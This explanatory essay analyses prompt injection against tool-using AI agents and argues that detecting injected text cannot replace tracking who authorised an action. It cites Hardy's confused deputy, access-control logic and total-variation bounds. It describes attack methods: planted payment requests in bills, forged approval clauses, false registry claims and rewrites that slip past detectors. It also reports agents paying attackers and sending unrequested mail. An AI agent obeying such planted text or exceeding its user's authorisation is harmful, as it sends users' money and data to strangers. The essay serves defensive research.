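# Can detecting injected instructions replace tracking where authority comes from?

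## What is the difference between detecting an injected instruction and tracking who gave it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a file store, a web browser or a bank account. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write text meant to make it do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or file rather than from the person typing.

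One defence is to inspect the text and try to recognise the injected instruction. Another is to record who each request came from and let only authorised parties cause actions.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates more tokens that form either a final reply or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call. On every pass, the model receives all the accumulated text: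 the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), the user's message, the model's earlier calls and whatever the tools returned.

Each item in the prompt has a role. Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out the policy behind this ranking, under which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have an authority level that settles conflicts. Agents also have a role for tool output. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), text in that role "should inform but not command".

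In the token sequence, a role is only a pair of special markers around a stretch of text, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how these markers differ between model families. The markers do not isolate the text they enclose. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that sources with different trust levels end up in one sequence, which the same layers of the network process. A role also doesn't reliably identify who wrote the text. For example, Codex places a description of the working directory in the user role, although the harness, not the user, writes it.

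*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tools. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one payment task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants the agent to send money to an account the attacker chooses.

1. The user types the request, and the harness adds it to the system prompt and the tool descriptions.
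2. The model responds with a call to the file-reading tool.
3. The tool returns the bill. Besides the amount due, the file contains a request to pay someone else.
4. The harness appends the file to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The model responds with a call to the payment tool, naming a payee and an amount.
6. The bank carries out the payment.

The example assumes that the genuine payment details survive next to the planted request. But *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a benchmark run of this same task in which the injection had overwritten those details, so no agent could have paid the right party.

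### Hardy's confused deputy

The bank has no reason to object at step 6 because the agent holds the user's valid login. Security researchers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on language use and write them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system,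 which checked the compiler's license and let it write over the billing records.

| Element | Hardy's compiler | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program with its own permissions | The compiler | The agent |
| The permission | Licence to write in SYSX | Access to the user's account |
| Party without that permission | The customer | The writer of the planted request |
| What that party supplied | The name of the billing file | The account to be paid |
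| Component that checked only the program's permission | The operating system | The bank |
| Damage | Lost billing records | Money sent to a stranger |

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both the customer who ran it and its licence, and it could not indicate to the operating system which of the two a given write relied on.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs, which resemble detection because each inspects the file name. The compiler could reject names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names containing SYSX, but that directory did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Any of these names is harmless when the right person supplies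 it. Tymshare's rules for opening a file kept growing until they needed fourteen boolean operators. Hardy instead recommended a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file, and a file name alone would not give anyone access.

The agent's situation is close to the compiler's but not identical. Tymshare's customer was a legitimate user of the compiler with authority over some files, though not this one, whereas the writer of the planted request has no authority over the bank account. The compiler's code also kept the two kinds of write apart and lacked only a way to express the difference. The agent's problem is harder because the harness joins the user's message and the stranger's file into one sequence before the model chooses an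 action. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

### Two questions and where each belongs in the loop

Detecting an injected instruction means judging whether text looks like an attack, while tracking authority means establishing who requested an action and whether they are allowed to request it.

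*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three senses of provenance. Claimed provenance is what a text states about its own origin, such as a line in the bill file saying it comes from the user. Role-based provenance is the text's position in the conversation, here a tool output. Authenticated provenance is an origin established outside the text, for instance by a code computed with a secret key that the writer does not have. Anyone who can write to the file can put a false claim in it, and only authenticated provenance gives a check something that an attacker cannot simply type.

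Knowing who gave an instruction does not establish that they had the authority to give it. Proof that a bill really came from the electricity company would not entitle the company to empty a customer's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps two graphs separate. One records who delegated authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A decision about a tool call needs both.

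Checking which user an agent is acting for does not show who wrote the instruction it is following. The security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant whose tool fetched any patient's record on request. A stricter system prompt stopped a direct request for another patient's record, but an indirect injection still got through. The engineers then made the tool check that the requested patient number matched the logged-in patient's, and the injection failed. That check is a good one, but it would not protect the banking customer, whose own agent pays from the customer's own account in the customer's own session. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the security engineer Nik Kale describes the gap as the difference between "who is making this request?" and "did anyone ask for this?" For the bill, the system must identify who wrote the payment request, and the agent's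 credentials don't show that.

The two defences also act at different steps. A detector usually runs between steps 3 and 4. In the AgentDojo tests, for example, Debenedetti and colleagues ran a small classifier over every tool output and aborted the agent when the classifier flagged one. Some detectors also read the user's request or the proposed payment, so they run at step 5, but they still score content.

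To track authority, the harness has to record the source of each text as it comes in, at steps 1 and 3, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. The decision whether to allow a proposed action comes between steps 5 and 6, just before the action takes effect, which Surapani and colleagues call the tool invocation moment. Ordinary program code can make that decision. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Progent, which uses a model to derive a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's request before any tool runs, then enforces the list on each call. In the paper's banking example, the user asked only about spending in March, and a transaction record contained a request to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the transfer because a question about spending doesn't authorize one, so the result didn't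 depend on whether the record looked suspicious.

The bill is a harder case because the user asked for a payment and left the payee to the file. A policy derived from the request therefore cannot simply forbid transfers. Whether it should accept the account number in the file depends on who wrote the file and what the user meant to let that person decide. Tracking sources focuses on these questions but does not fully settle them.

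### Four measures of error

In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 bills, 20 of which contain a planted payment request. A detector scores each bill and withholds those that score above a threshold. It withholds 15 of the 20 bills with planted requests and 49 of the 980 honest ones.

The five planted requests that get through are missed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections to test defences, shows how a detector can miss an attack on this same task. A detector called PIGuard removed almost all of a crude injection, leaving the agent a harmless fragment. When the benchmark wrote the same attacker's goal as an ordinary bill, PIGuard passed the file unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill settled.

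The 49 honest bills are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Bills are bound to cause some false alarms because they ask for money. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their detector raised too many false alarms and noticeably reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Correct alarms also reduce that number if the response is to stop the agent. In the tables of *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the share of banking tasks completed under attack falls from 78 to 34 per cent when a detector is switched on, and both kinds of alarm contribute to that drop.

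The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It can be lower than the share of missed attacks, because the model may ignore an injection that reaches it. If a detector misses five of 20 attacks and the agent pays the wrong party in three of those five, the attack success rate is 15 per cent. Gupta and Tembey therefore distinguish missed injections from successful attacks. They prepared 2,000 injections for each of two models, and 800 succeeded against one and 569 against the other. They had replaced some failed attacks with stronger ones, so these figures describe only their test set.

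AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen planted bill higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It doesn't measure how many honest customers the bank would inconvenience at a given threshold, and it depends heavily on which attacks are included. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, a detector that reads the model's internal attention patterns reached an AUROC of 0.949 on injections that succeeded against a Qwen model and 0.691 on those that failed.

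### What a substitute would have to do

A detector can replace tracking authority if, in a system that keeps no record of sources, it protects as well as an authority check would. It must let through no more unauthorised payments and block no more authorised ones than that check would, even when attackers know the detector is there.

The condition about records matters because detectors often rely on a record of who wrote the text. The classifier in AgentDojo ran only on tool outputs, so the harness had already separated the user's words from everyone else's. Without that separation, the detector must also decide whether "pay this account" in the user's own message is an attack. Fei and colleagues state the condition strictly, calling a pipeline text-only if nothing in its input besides the text itself shows who wrote which bytes.

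Few people dispute the much weaker claim that detectors help. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25 per cent of cases, and defences such as a detector cut the rate to 8 per cent. In the invented example, if the agent would have paid 12 of the 20 planted requests without a detector, the detector prevented nine thefts. A bank could reasonably want the detector for that reason and still need to know who asked for the other three payments.

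Role labels, where the harness supplies them, are not enough to track who gave an instruction either. Fei and colleagues note that these labels can distinguish the user's words from a tool's output, but a genuine bill and a forged one get the same label because both come in through the same file-reading tool.

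## Why can the same words be a legitimate request in one case and an injected command in another?

An honest bill and a forged one can have identical wording, yet the agent should pay only the honest one.

1. Whether an agent should carry out a request depends on who made it and on what that party may ask for.
2. Different parties can write the same words.
3. Therefore the words alone do not settle whether the agent should carry out the request.

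Both premises have exceptions, and the exceptions limit what the conclusion covers.

### One sentence in four places

Suppose a user who owns a small firm has an agent that can read her mail, open her files and send email. In each case, the agent reads the sentence "Send the March invoices to this address", followed by the same email address.

If she types the sentence herself, the agent should send the invoices, because they are hers to share. But even her own request is not always enough. Surapani and colleagues point out that the company that deploys an agent can prohibit actions its users request.

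Now suppose she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and an email from a stranger contains the same sentence. The agent should mention in the summary that someone asked for the invoices, but not send them.

The agent should follow the same request for invoices if it comes in an email from the user's accountant and the user has told the agent to send the accountant whatever that email asks for to finish the March accounts. That instruction would not cover a request in the same email for staff medical records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use cases like this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue against defences that cut an agent off from outside content.

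Finally, she asks for a summary of a report on invoice fraud, and the report quotes the sentence from a fraudster's letter. The report's author is not asking anyone to send invoices. The agent may repeat the sentence in its summary but should not act on it.

A detector that receives only the sentence gets the same input in all four cases, so it returns the same score. The surrounding text differs, since an email has a signature and a report has quotation marks, but the stranger writes the whole email and can sign it with the accountant's name.

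### Does it always matter who is asking?

The first premise is not true of every request, because sometimes the content alone is enough to decide. An agent should refuse to help plan a robbery whoever asks, and it can safely tell the user that a supplier's office will close on Friday whoever sent the notice. The argument depends only on requests between these extremes, where one party is entitled to the action and another is not. Most payments, file sharing, deletions and outgoing mail are of this kind, and these are the actions attackers want.

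Philosophers of law have reached a similar view of commands. H. L. A. Hart argued in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997), the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, that understanding law requires the idea of a special kind of reason for action, which he called content-independent. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, explains it with a parent who tells a child to go to bed. If the parent says "eat your peas" instead, the child still has a reason to obey, but by doing something else. If a stranger says "go to bed", the child has no such reason. So the existence and weight of the reason depend on who gave the command, and the words determine only which action it favours. Adams also accepts that an egregiously unjust law does not oblige anyone to obey it, so a proper source is not always sufficient.

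Whether a request is legitimate also depends on what the sender may ask for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which an agent works for a principal in an organisation. A colleague forwards an outsider's message and asks the agent to do an internal task that the principal has authorised, such as opening a ticket, and to send the outsider a message that the principal has not approved. With no explicit limit on outside contact, the agent wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios when it ran on gpt-5.2, 34 per cent on gpt-5.4 and 6 per cent on claude-sonnet-4-6. When the principal added that outside communication needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 per cent for gpt-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Both requests came from the same colleague in the same thread, so a system could not have told them apart by recording only the sender. It would also have needed a record of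 what the colleague was allowed to request.

### The source of a request in access-control logic

Decades ago, computer security made the source of a request part of the decision to allow it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a standard model in which a guard, called a reference monitor, controls access to each file or device. The monitor allows or denies a request based on the principal making it, the operation, and a rule listing which principals may perform that operation. Authentication identifies the principal, answering "Who said this?", and authorization applies the rule, answering "Who is trusted to access this?"

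In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) turned the model into a logic. Its basic formula is "*A* says *s*", where *A* is a principal and *s* is a statement. Requests count as statements too. Lampson and colleagues interpreted "read this file" as "it would be a good thing to read this file", which can be true or false. The formula "*A* controls *s*" is shorthand for "if *A* says *s*, then *s*", and an access list for *s* is a list of such formulas.

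Let *s* be the statement "the March invoices should go to this address". From "User says *s*" and the access-list entry "User controls *s*", the monitor can derive *s* and release the invoices. From "Stranger says *s*", with no access-list entry for the stranger, it can derive nothing about *s*. The two cases differ only in who says *s* and whether the access list gives that speaker control over it.

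Two further pieces of the logic handle the accountant and the report.

*A* speaks for *B* if, whenever *A* says something, the monitor may treat it as though *B* had said it. Lampson and colleagues use this relation for channels as well as people, because a person can reach a program only through something like a keyboard or a network connection. The monitor therefore has to infer "User says *s*" from "the message box says *s*" and "the message box speaks for User". It cannot make the same inference from an inbox that accepts mail from anyone, because that inbox does not speak for any one person.

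A principal can also delegate. Under what Lampson and colleagues call the handoff axiom, if *A* says that *B* speaks for *A*, then *B* does speak for *A*. The statement must come from *A*. The user can therefore let the accountant speak for her, but a stranger who writes that the user has already approved a request gains no authority by doing so, because the user didn't say it. Lampson and colleagues add that the unrestricted axiom is too powerful in some settings, and they allow a narrower relation that covers only certain statements. The accountant needs only the narrower relation, limited to the March accounts.

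"*B* quoting *A* says *s*" means that *B* says that *A* says *s*. This does not prove that *A* said *s*, since *B* may be mistaken or lying. Abadi and colleagues distinguish quoting from "*B* for *A*", which requires *A* to have delegated authority to *B*.

| Where the sentence appears | What the monitor knows about the speaker | What else it knows | Does *s* follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | User says *s* | User controls *s* | Yes |
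| Stranger's email | Stranger says *s* | Nothing relevant | No |
| Accountant's email | Accountant says *s* | User says the accountant speaks for her on the March accounts; User controls *s* | Yes |
| Quoted in the report | Author says that the fraudster says *s* | Nothing relevant | No |

The logic applies only once someone has established which channel a statement arrived on, and Lampson and colleagues state that their theory assumes such facts. Much of the difficulty in an agent lies here, because the harness may record the source of a text and the model may still reason as though the source did not matter.

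*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows this happening with statements of fact. An agent has to choose between two software packages by reading their descriptions in a public registry. The publisher of one package adds a false sentence saying that the rival package is no longer under development. That sentence would be a useful notice from the rival's own publisher, but a competitor has no standing to make the claim. The registry records who published each description, but the agent receives only the text. In 72 such pairs, the agent chose the attacker's package every time. When Louck and colleagues labelled each description as the speech of its publisher, the agent repeated the label but still reasoned from the claim, and chose the attacker's package all 72 times. Across thirteen other agents, the attack worked in about half of all decisions. The source has to affect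 the decision itself, which a label in the prompt did not achieve.

### Can different parties always write the same words?

The second premise seems trivial for ordinary sentences, which anyone can copy, but digital signatures are an exception. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a message that passes the check against the public key, so the characters of a signed message do indicate who produced them. As Lampson and colleagues note, this assurance survives forwarding, so a signed request could pass through an untrusted mailbox and still be traceable to its signer.

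But to verify a signature, the checker has to know whose key made it, and that knowledge comes from a record outside the message, so a program that verifies signatures is already tracking sources. A signature also doesn't show that a request is current. If someone resends a signed request from last spring, the signature is still genuine. Abadi and colleagues leave this problem of replayed messages outside their logic.

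Without a key, a message's contents cannot prove where it came from. Lampson and colleagues consider a sender who tries to authenticate a channel by describing it as the channel that carries this message. The description fails because anyone can copy the message onto another channel, where the same words will refer to the wrong channel.

The conclusion therefore applies to unsigned text containing requests that only some parties may make, which is most of what an agent reads and acts on. It implies that two identically worded requests can require different responses, but not that wording is useless as evidence.

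### The paired-email experiment

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails to a user whose assistant can send mail. The emails in each pair have the same body except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One email adds that a company framework has already cleared the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other adds only that an automated reply from the assistant would be fine. The researchers told the model to avoid familiar prompt-injection phrases, keep the two emails within 15 words of each other in length, and mention the assistant or an automated reply in both.

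Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired each email with each of two user instructions. The restrictive one asks only for something like a summary of pending legal mail, and the permissive one asks the assistant to reply and confirm receipt. The assistant should send nothing under the restrictive instruction and reply under the permissive one, whichever clause the email contains.

They first tested two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails without the user's instruction. A successful detector should score the emails claiming prior approval above the neutral ones. Both performed close to chance. Prompt Guard 2 reached an AUROC of 0.59, and Prompt Guard reached 0.43, which means it ranked the neutral email higher slightly more often than not.

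This result reflects only what these two detectors had learned to recognise, and the emails were written without that vocabulary. Because the clauses differ, another detector could probably learn to spot claims of prior approval, but it would also flag emails in which the approval was real. Even a perfect AUROC on this test would not settle whether to send a reply, because an email that claims prior approval still deserves one if the user asked for it.

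The second test measured what agents did. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared LLaMA-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a LLaMA model further trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral clause | Summary only, claimed approval | Reply requested, neutral clause | Reply requested, claimed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
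| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Correct behaviour | 0 | 0 | about 100 | about 100 |

When the user had asked only for a summary, LLaMA still mistakenly sent an email in about half of cases. The false claim of approval added only 4.2 percentage points to this rate for LLaMA and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models failed mostly by treating a stranger's polite invitation to reply as a request from the user. The user's own instruction did have an effect, since permission to reply raised LLaMA's rate by more than 40 percentage points, but LLaMA often replied without it.

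The system prompt probably raised these rates. It told the agent to act whenever appropriate, listed common communication norms among the grounds for acting, and told it to send mail without checking with the user. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial assistants send mail unasked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign did worse because its training assumed a simpler situation, in which outside content should never lead to action, and this conflicted with the prompt's conditional permission to act.

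### Most real injections do read differently

A defender of detection can reply that these emails are artificial and that real attackers rarely write so discreetly. The same paper has good evidence for this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 4,300 injections from LLMail-Inject, a collection that people wrote for a public hacking challenge. The injections were hidden in harmless emails, and both models were asked to summarise the mail and raise an alert about anything suspicious. LLaMA flagged 89.8 per cent and SecAlign 54.6 per cent, and neither model sent any email. These figures don't measure false alarms, so a model that flagged every email would score 100 per cent, but LLaMA evidently recognised most of these injections without special training.

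Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that many crude injections make false claims about where a request comes from or what permits it. An attacker may disguise a line in an email as a system message, or tell the agent to disregard its earlier instructions as though the attacker were entitled to cancel them. People with that authority seldom need to put such things in an email, so the phrases are a useful warning sign.

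Detection works in those cases because wording happens to correlate with source. The first premise is about what entitles someone to have an action carried out, so it holds however well wording predicts source. A bank clerk may catch most forged cheques by their bad spelling, but a well-spelled cheque still needs the account holder's signature.

Wording can also be a poor guide to source, because a legitimate request can look suspicious and an injected command can look ordinary. A user who changes her mind may tell the agent to forget her earlier instructions, which is a classic warning sign in an email but proper in her own message box. An attacker needs suspicious wording mainly when the agent would otherwise have no reason to act. If the user has told the agent to send her accountant whatever the accountant's email asks for, an impostor can write "Send the March invoices to this address"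 and give an address that isn't the accountant's.

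## Can it be proved that no detector working from text alone can tell whose request it reads?

This can be proved if forgers write each possible text as often as genuine senders do. Otherwise, the provable limit on detection depends on how much genuine and forged texts differ, because a detector can use any recurring difference.

An impostor who copies an accountant's email and changes only the address leaves few such differences. In 2026 three groups of researchers worked out what this means for a detector or an agent. Their short proofs all depend on how far apart two sets of possible inputs are, which statisticians measure with total variation distance.

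### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software that looks for AI-written essays, defines it in the standard way, as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text can come from both.

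Suppose that every bill an agent reads is one of three kinds, and that genuine and forged bills of the same kind cannot be told apart. The figures are invented.

| Kind of bill | Share of genuine bills | Share of forged bills | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 60% | 45% | +15 |
| Reminder of an earlier bill | 35% | 30% | +5 |
| Notice that the payee's account has changed | 5% | 25% | −20 |

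Ordinary bills and reminders together make up 95 per cent of genuine bills and 75 per cent of forged ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. No other grouping gives a larger difference, so the TV is 0.2. Halving the sum of the three absolute differences gives the same answer.

### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues consider a pipeline that decides from text alone whether to permit a sensitive action, such as a payment to the account named in a bill. The pipeline can contain several models and make random choices. A simple example is a detector that passes or withholds bills without any record of who wrote them.

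Let *G* be the share of genuine bills the pipeline admits and *F* the share of forged bills it admits. Fei and colleagues prove that *G* − *F* is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the pipeline reads when the bill is genuine and when it is forged.

1. For any particular text, the pipeline has some chance of admitting the payment. That chance is the same whether a genuine sender or a forger wrote the text, because the pipeline receives the same input.
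2. *G* is the average of these chances, weighted by how often each text occurs when the sender is genuine. *F* is the average of the same chances, weighted by how often each text occurs when the sender is a forger.
3. In *G* − *F*, each text therefore contributes its chance of admission multiplied by its genuine frequency minus its forged frequency.
4. Only texts that are more frequent among genuine bills contribute a positive amount. A chance cannot be more than 1 or less than 0, so *G* − *F* cannot exceed the sum of the positive differences, which is the TV.
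5. A pipeline that always admits the texts more frequent among genuine bills, and refuses all others, collects every positive difference and no negative one. For that pipeline, *G* − *F* equals the TV.

Step 5 shows that the bound is as low as it can be. It doesn't show how to build the best pipeline, because the designer would need to know how often genuine senders and forgers write each possible text. Fei and colleagues therefore present it as an existence statement.

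With a TV of 0.2, a detector that admits 95 per cent of genuine bills must admit at least 75 per cent of forged ones. In the table, a detector that withholds only the notices of a changed account reaches this limit. Other settings separate genuine bills from forged ones less well. To admit 99 per cent of genuine bills, the detector would also have to admit four-fifths of the notices, and so 95 per cent of forged bills. If it admitted only ordinary bills, it would admit 60 per cent of genuine bills and 45 per cent of forged ones, a gap of 15 points rather than 20.

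The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best trade-off at each setting. The designer admits texts in order of how much more likely they are among genuine bills than among forged ones, and stops when enough genuine bills have passed.

The bound restricts a detector much less when the total variation distance is high. At a distance of 0.9, a detector that admits 95 per cent of genuine bills might admit as few as 5 per cent of forged ones.

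### The legitimate twin

Fei and colleagues call the genuine record that a forged one imitates its "legitimate twin". Their corollary covers a perfect imitation, in which the attacker writes in the same format as genuine records and draws values, such as account numbers, from the same distribution. The rest of what the pipeline reads must also not depend on who wrote the record. The total variation distance (TV) between forged and genuine inputs is then 0, and every text-only pipeline admits the forged value as often as a genuine one. If a detector admits 95 per cent of genuine bills, it also admits 95 per cent of forged ones, and it can stop every forged bill only by stopping every genuine one.

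Both conditions can fail. The attacker has to name an account they control, so the account number on a forged electricity bill will differ from the company's usual one. If the agent's input includes a year of earlier bills, the new number stands out and the TV rises. It doesn't rise to 1, because companies sometimes change banks, and a genuine notice of a change also contains an unfamiliar number.

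Fei and colleagues have some experimental evidence on which attacks have twins. They asked two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5, to summarise agent sessions in which an attacker had planted an account number or other identifier. When the planted text was an instruction, the models flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the identifier. The researchers then rewrote the planted text as data, using plain business prose, a bare account field, or a notice the user's task told the agent to act on. Both models still kept the account but mostly did not flag it. The experiment shows that an attacker can remove the difference these models relied on, at least where the user's task calls for the planted value. It does not show that the TV was 0, because the rewritten texts may have differed from genuine ones in ways the models missed.

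The same paper treats injected instructions as having no legitimate counterpart, because they address the model. Whether this holds depends on the agent's job. An agent allowed to act on an accountant's emails receives genuine instructions by email, which an impostor can imitate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents normally follow instructions from outside the user's message when they work with third parties, stored memories and skill files (written procedures that an agent loads).

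### Why a more capable detector cannot pass the bound

A larger model or more training data can change the chance that a detector admits each text. The proof assumes nothing about how those chances arise, so it covers every such detector, and also a human expert who reads the same text. In the table, a detector that admits bills at random has a gap of 0 between genuine and forged bills. One that withholds half of the change notices has a gap of 10 points, and one that withholds all of them has a gap of 20, the largest possible.

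A more capable detector can, however, show that the TV was larger than people thought, because TV depends on the whole text and not only on the features that today's detectors use. If forged reminders tended to have a slightly odd date format, a detector that used this difference could split the reminders into two kinds and separate the bills better than the table suggests.

For this reason, tests of detectors can only give a lower bound on the TV. If a detector admits 95 per cent of honest bills and 25 per cent of forged ones, and these rates are measured accurately, the TV between those bills is at least 0.7. A detector's failure is only weak evidence that the TV is low, since a better detector might succeed. To establish that the TV is low, a researcher needs an argument about how forgers write their texts, for example that they copy last month's bill and replace one number.

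The same inequality limits software that looks for AI-written essays. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* explains, the share of AI essays it catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the TV between human and AI writing. The makers of that software have an advantage because they can query AI systems to learn what their output looks like, whereas an attacker chooses the distribution of injected text.

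### Recovering the source from inside the model

A language model converts text into vectors of numbers, called hidden states, at each of its layers. A defence could search these vectors for traces of where the text came from. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) derives a lower limit on the error of any method that tries this. In the paper, trusted text comes from the application's developer and untrusted text comes from anyone else. If both are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of hidden states that trusted and untrusted text produce.

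At a TV of 0, the best method is wrong half the time, like a coin toss, and at a TV of 0.2 it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. In the table of bills, the best detector wrongly withholds 5 per cent of genuine bills and wrongly admits 75 per cent of forged ones, which also averages 40 per cent.

This formula is standard in statistics, so the result depends on showing that the TV is below 1. That is easy for single tokens, because a word like "the" starts with the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues found that between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in user messages. But a detector isn't expected to identify an author from one word. Hidden states also reflect the surrounding text, and the paper assumes that their trusted and untrusted distributions overlap.

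Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 300 sequences of each type. They measured distance by maximum mean discrepancy instead of TV, and it rose from 0.61 at the input layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. These values do not convert into a TV distance, and even two distributions with no overlap can have a small maximum mean discrepancy. The assumption is plausible, but the measurements do not establish it.

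Experiments by Ye and colleagues gave mixed results. They wrapped the same web text in the markers for five different roles and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the role from the model's hidden states. Since only the markers differed, their effect was all the probes could learn. On a correctly marked conversation, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning, against 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the model's replies. The reasoning still scored high after the researchers removed the markers, so the probes were also responding to style.

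When Ye and colleagues put user-style text inside tool markers, probes on four open models still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's and never more than 20 per cent of being tool output. Pant and colleagues assume this kind of overlap. Their formula, however, concerns the best possible method, whereas these probes were simple linear classifiers trained on neutral text. A classifier trained on cases where style and marker conflict might find traces of the marker that these probes missed.

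Pant and colleagues also consider an attacker who chooses the untrusted text to make its vectors resemble those of trusted text. The same formula applies, with the smallest TV the attacker can reach. They expect this minimum to fall as the attacker's budget grows, but do not prove it.

The limit applies only inside the model. The harness can already identify which text came from the developer, and it can pass that information to a policy engine, ordinary program code that decides on tool calls. Pant and colleagues exclude such engines from their result. They also exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or whose structure prevents untrusted text from influencing control decisions. Like role labels, these designs alone would not separate a genuine bill from a forged one. The text-only bound still applies to a check outside the model if nothing in its input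 shows who wrote the bill.

The paper's main theorem concerns semantic-faithful control, not whether a detector can tell whose request it reads. A model has this property if its decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory depend on what untrusted text means and not on how someone encoded it. Training covers finitely many encodings, so it cannot guarantee the property for all of them. The proof concludes from this that the property fails, but a model could happen to behave consistently on encodings it never saw. Even if the property held, it would not protect against a forged bill, because the model would have to treat a genuine bill and a forged one alike if they meant the same thing.

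### When two situations look identical

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit without using frequencies. One of their examples is an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the firm may lose the account. The agent should confirm if this is true, but if the sender made it up, the same argument is an attack, and the agent may have no evidence to tell which.

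In their model, the agent's observation is all the verified evidence and unverified information available when it decides, including the conversation history, memory, tool outputs and the results of any checks. Suppose an attacker produces a state where the action is wrong but the observation is the same as in a state where the action is right. The agent then acts with the same probability *p* in both states, so it wrongly acts with probability *p* in one and wrongly holds back with probability 1 − *p* in the other. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that confirms such meetings 10 per cent of the time fails the honest sender 90 per cent of the time. An agent that never randomises always errs in one of the two states.

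This is closely related to the text-only bound. If *G* − *F* is at most the TV, then the share of genuine bills withheld plus the share of forged bills admitted is at least 1 − TV, which is 1 when the TV is 0. The lowest possible error rate for recovering the source inside a model is half of 1 − TV, because it averages the two errors instead of adding them. The three results differ mainly in what the input is.

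| Result | Input to the decision | Provable limit | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | All the text a pipeline reads | *G* − *F* is at most the TV | The input holds no record of who wrote the text; for a perfect twin, the forger also matches genuine records |
| Pant and colleagues | Vectors inside the model | Error is at least ½(1 − TV) | The vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap |
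| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Everything the agent observes, including the results of checks | The two error probabilities add up to 1 | An attacker can produce exactly the same observation |

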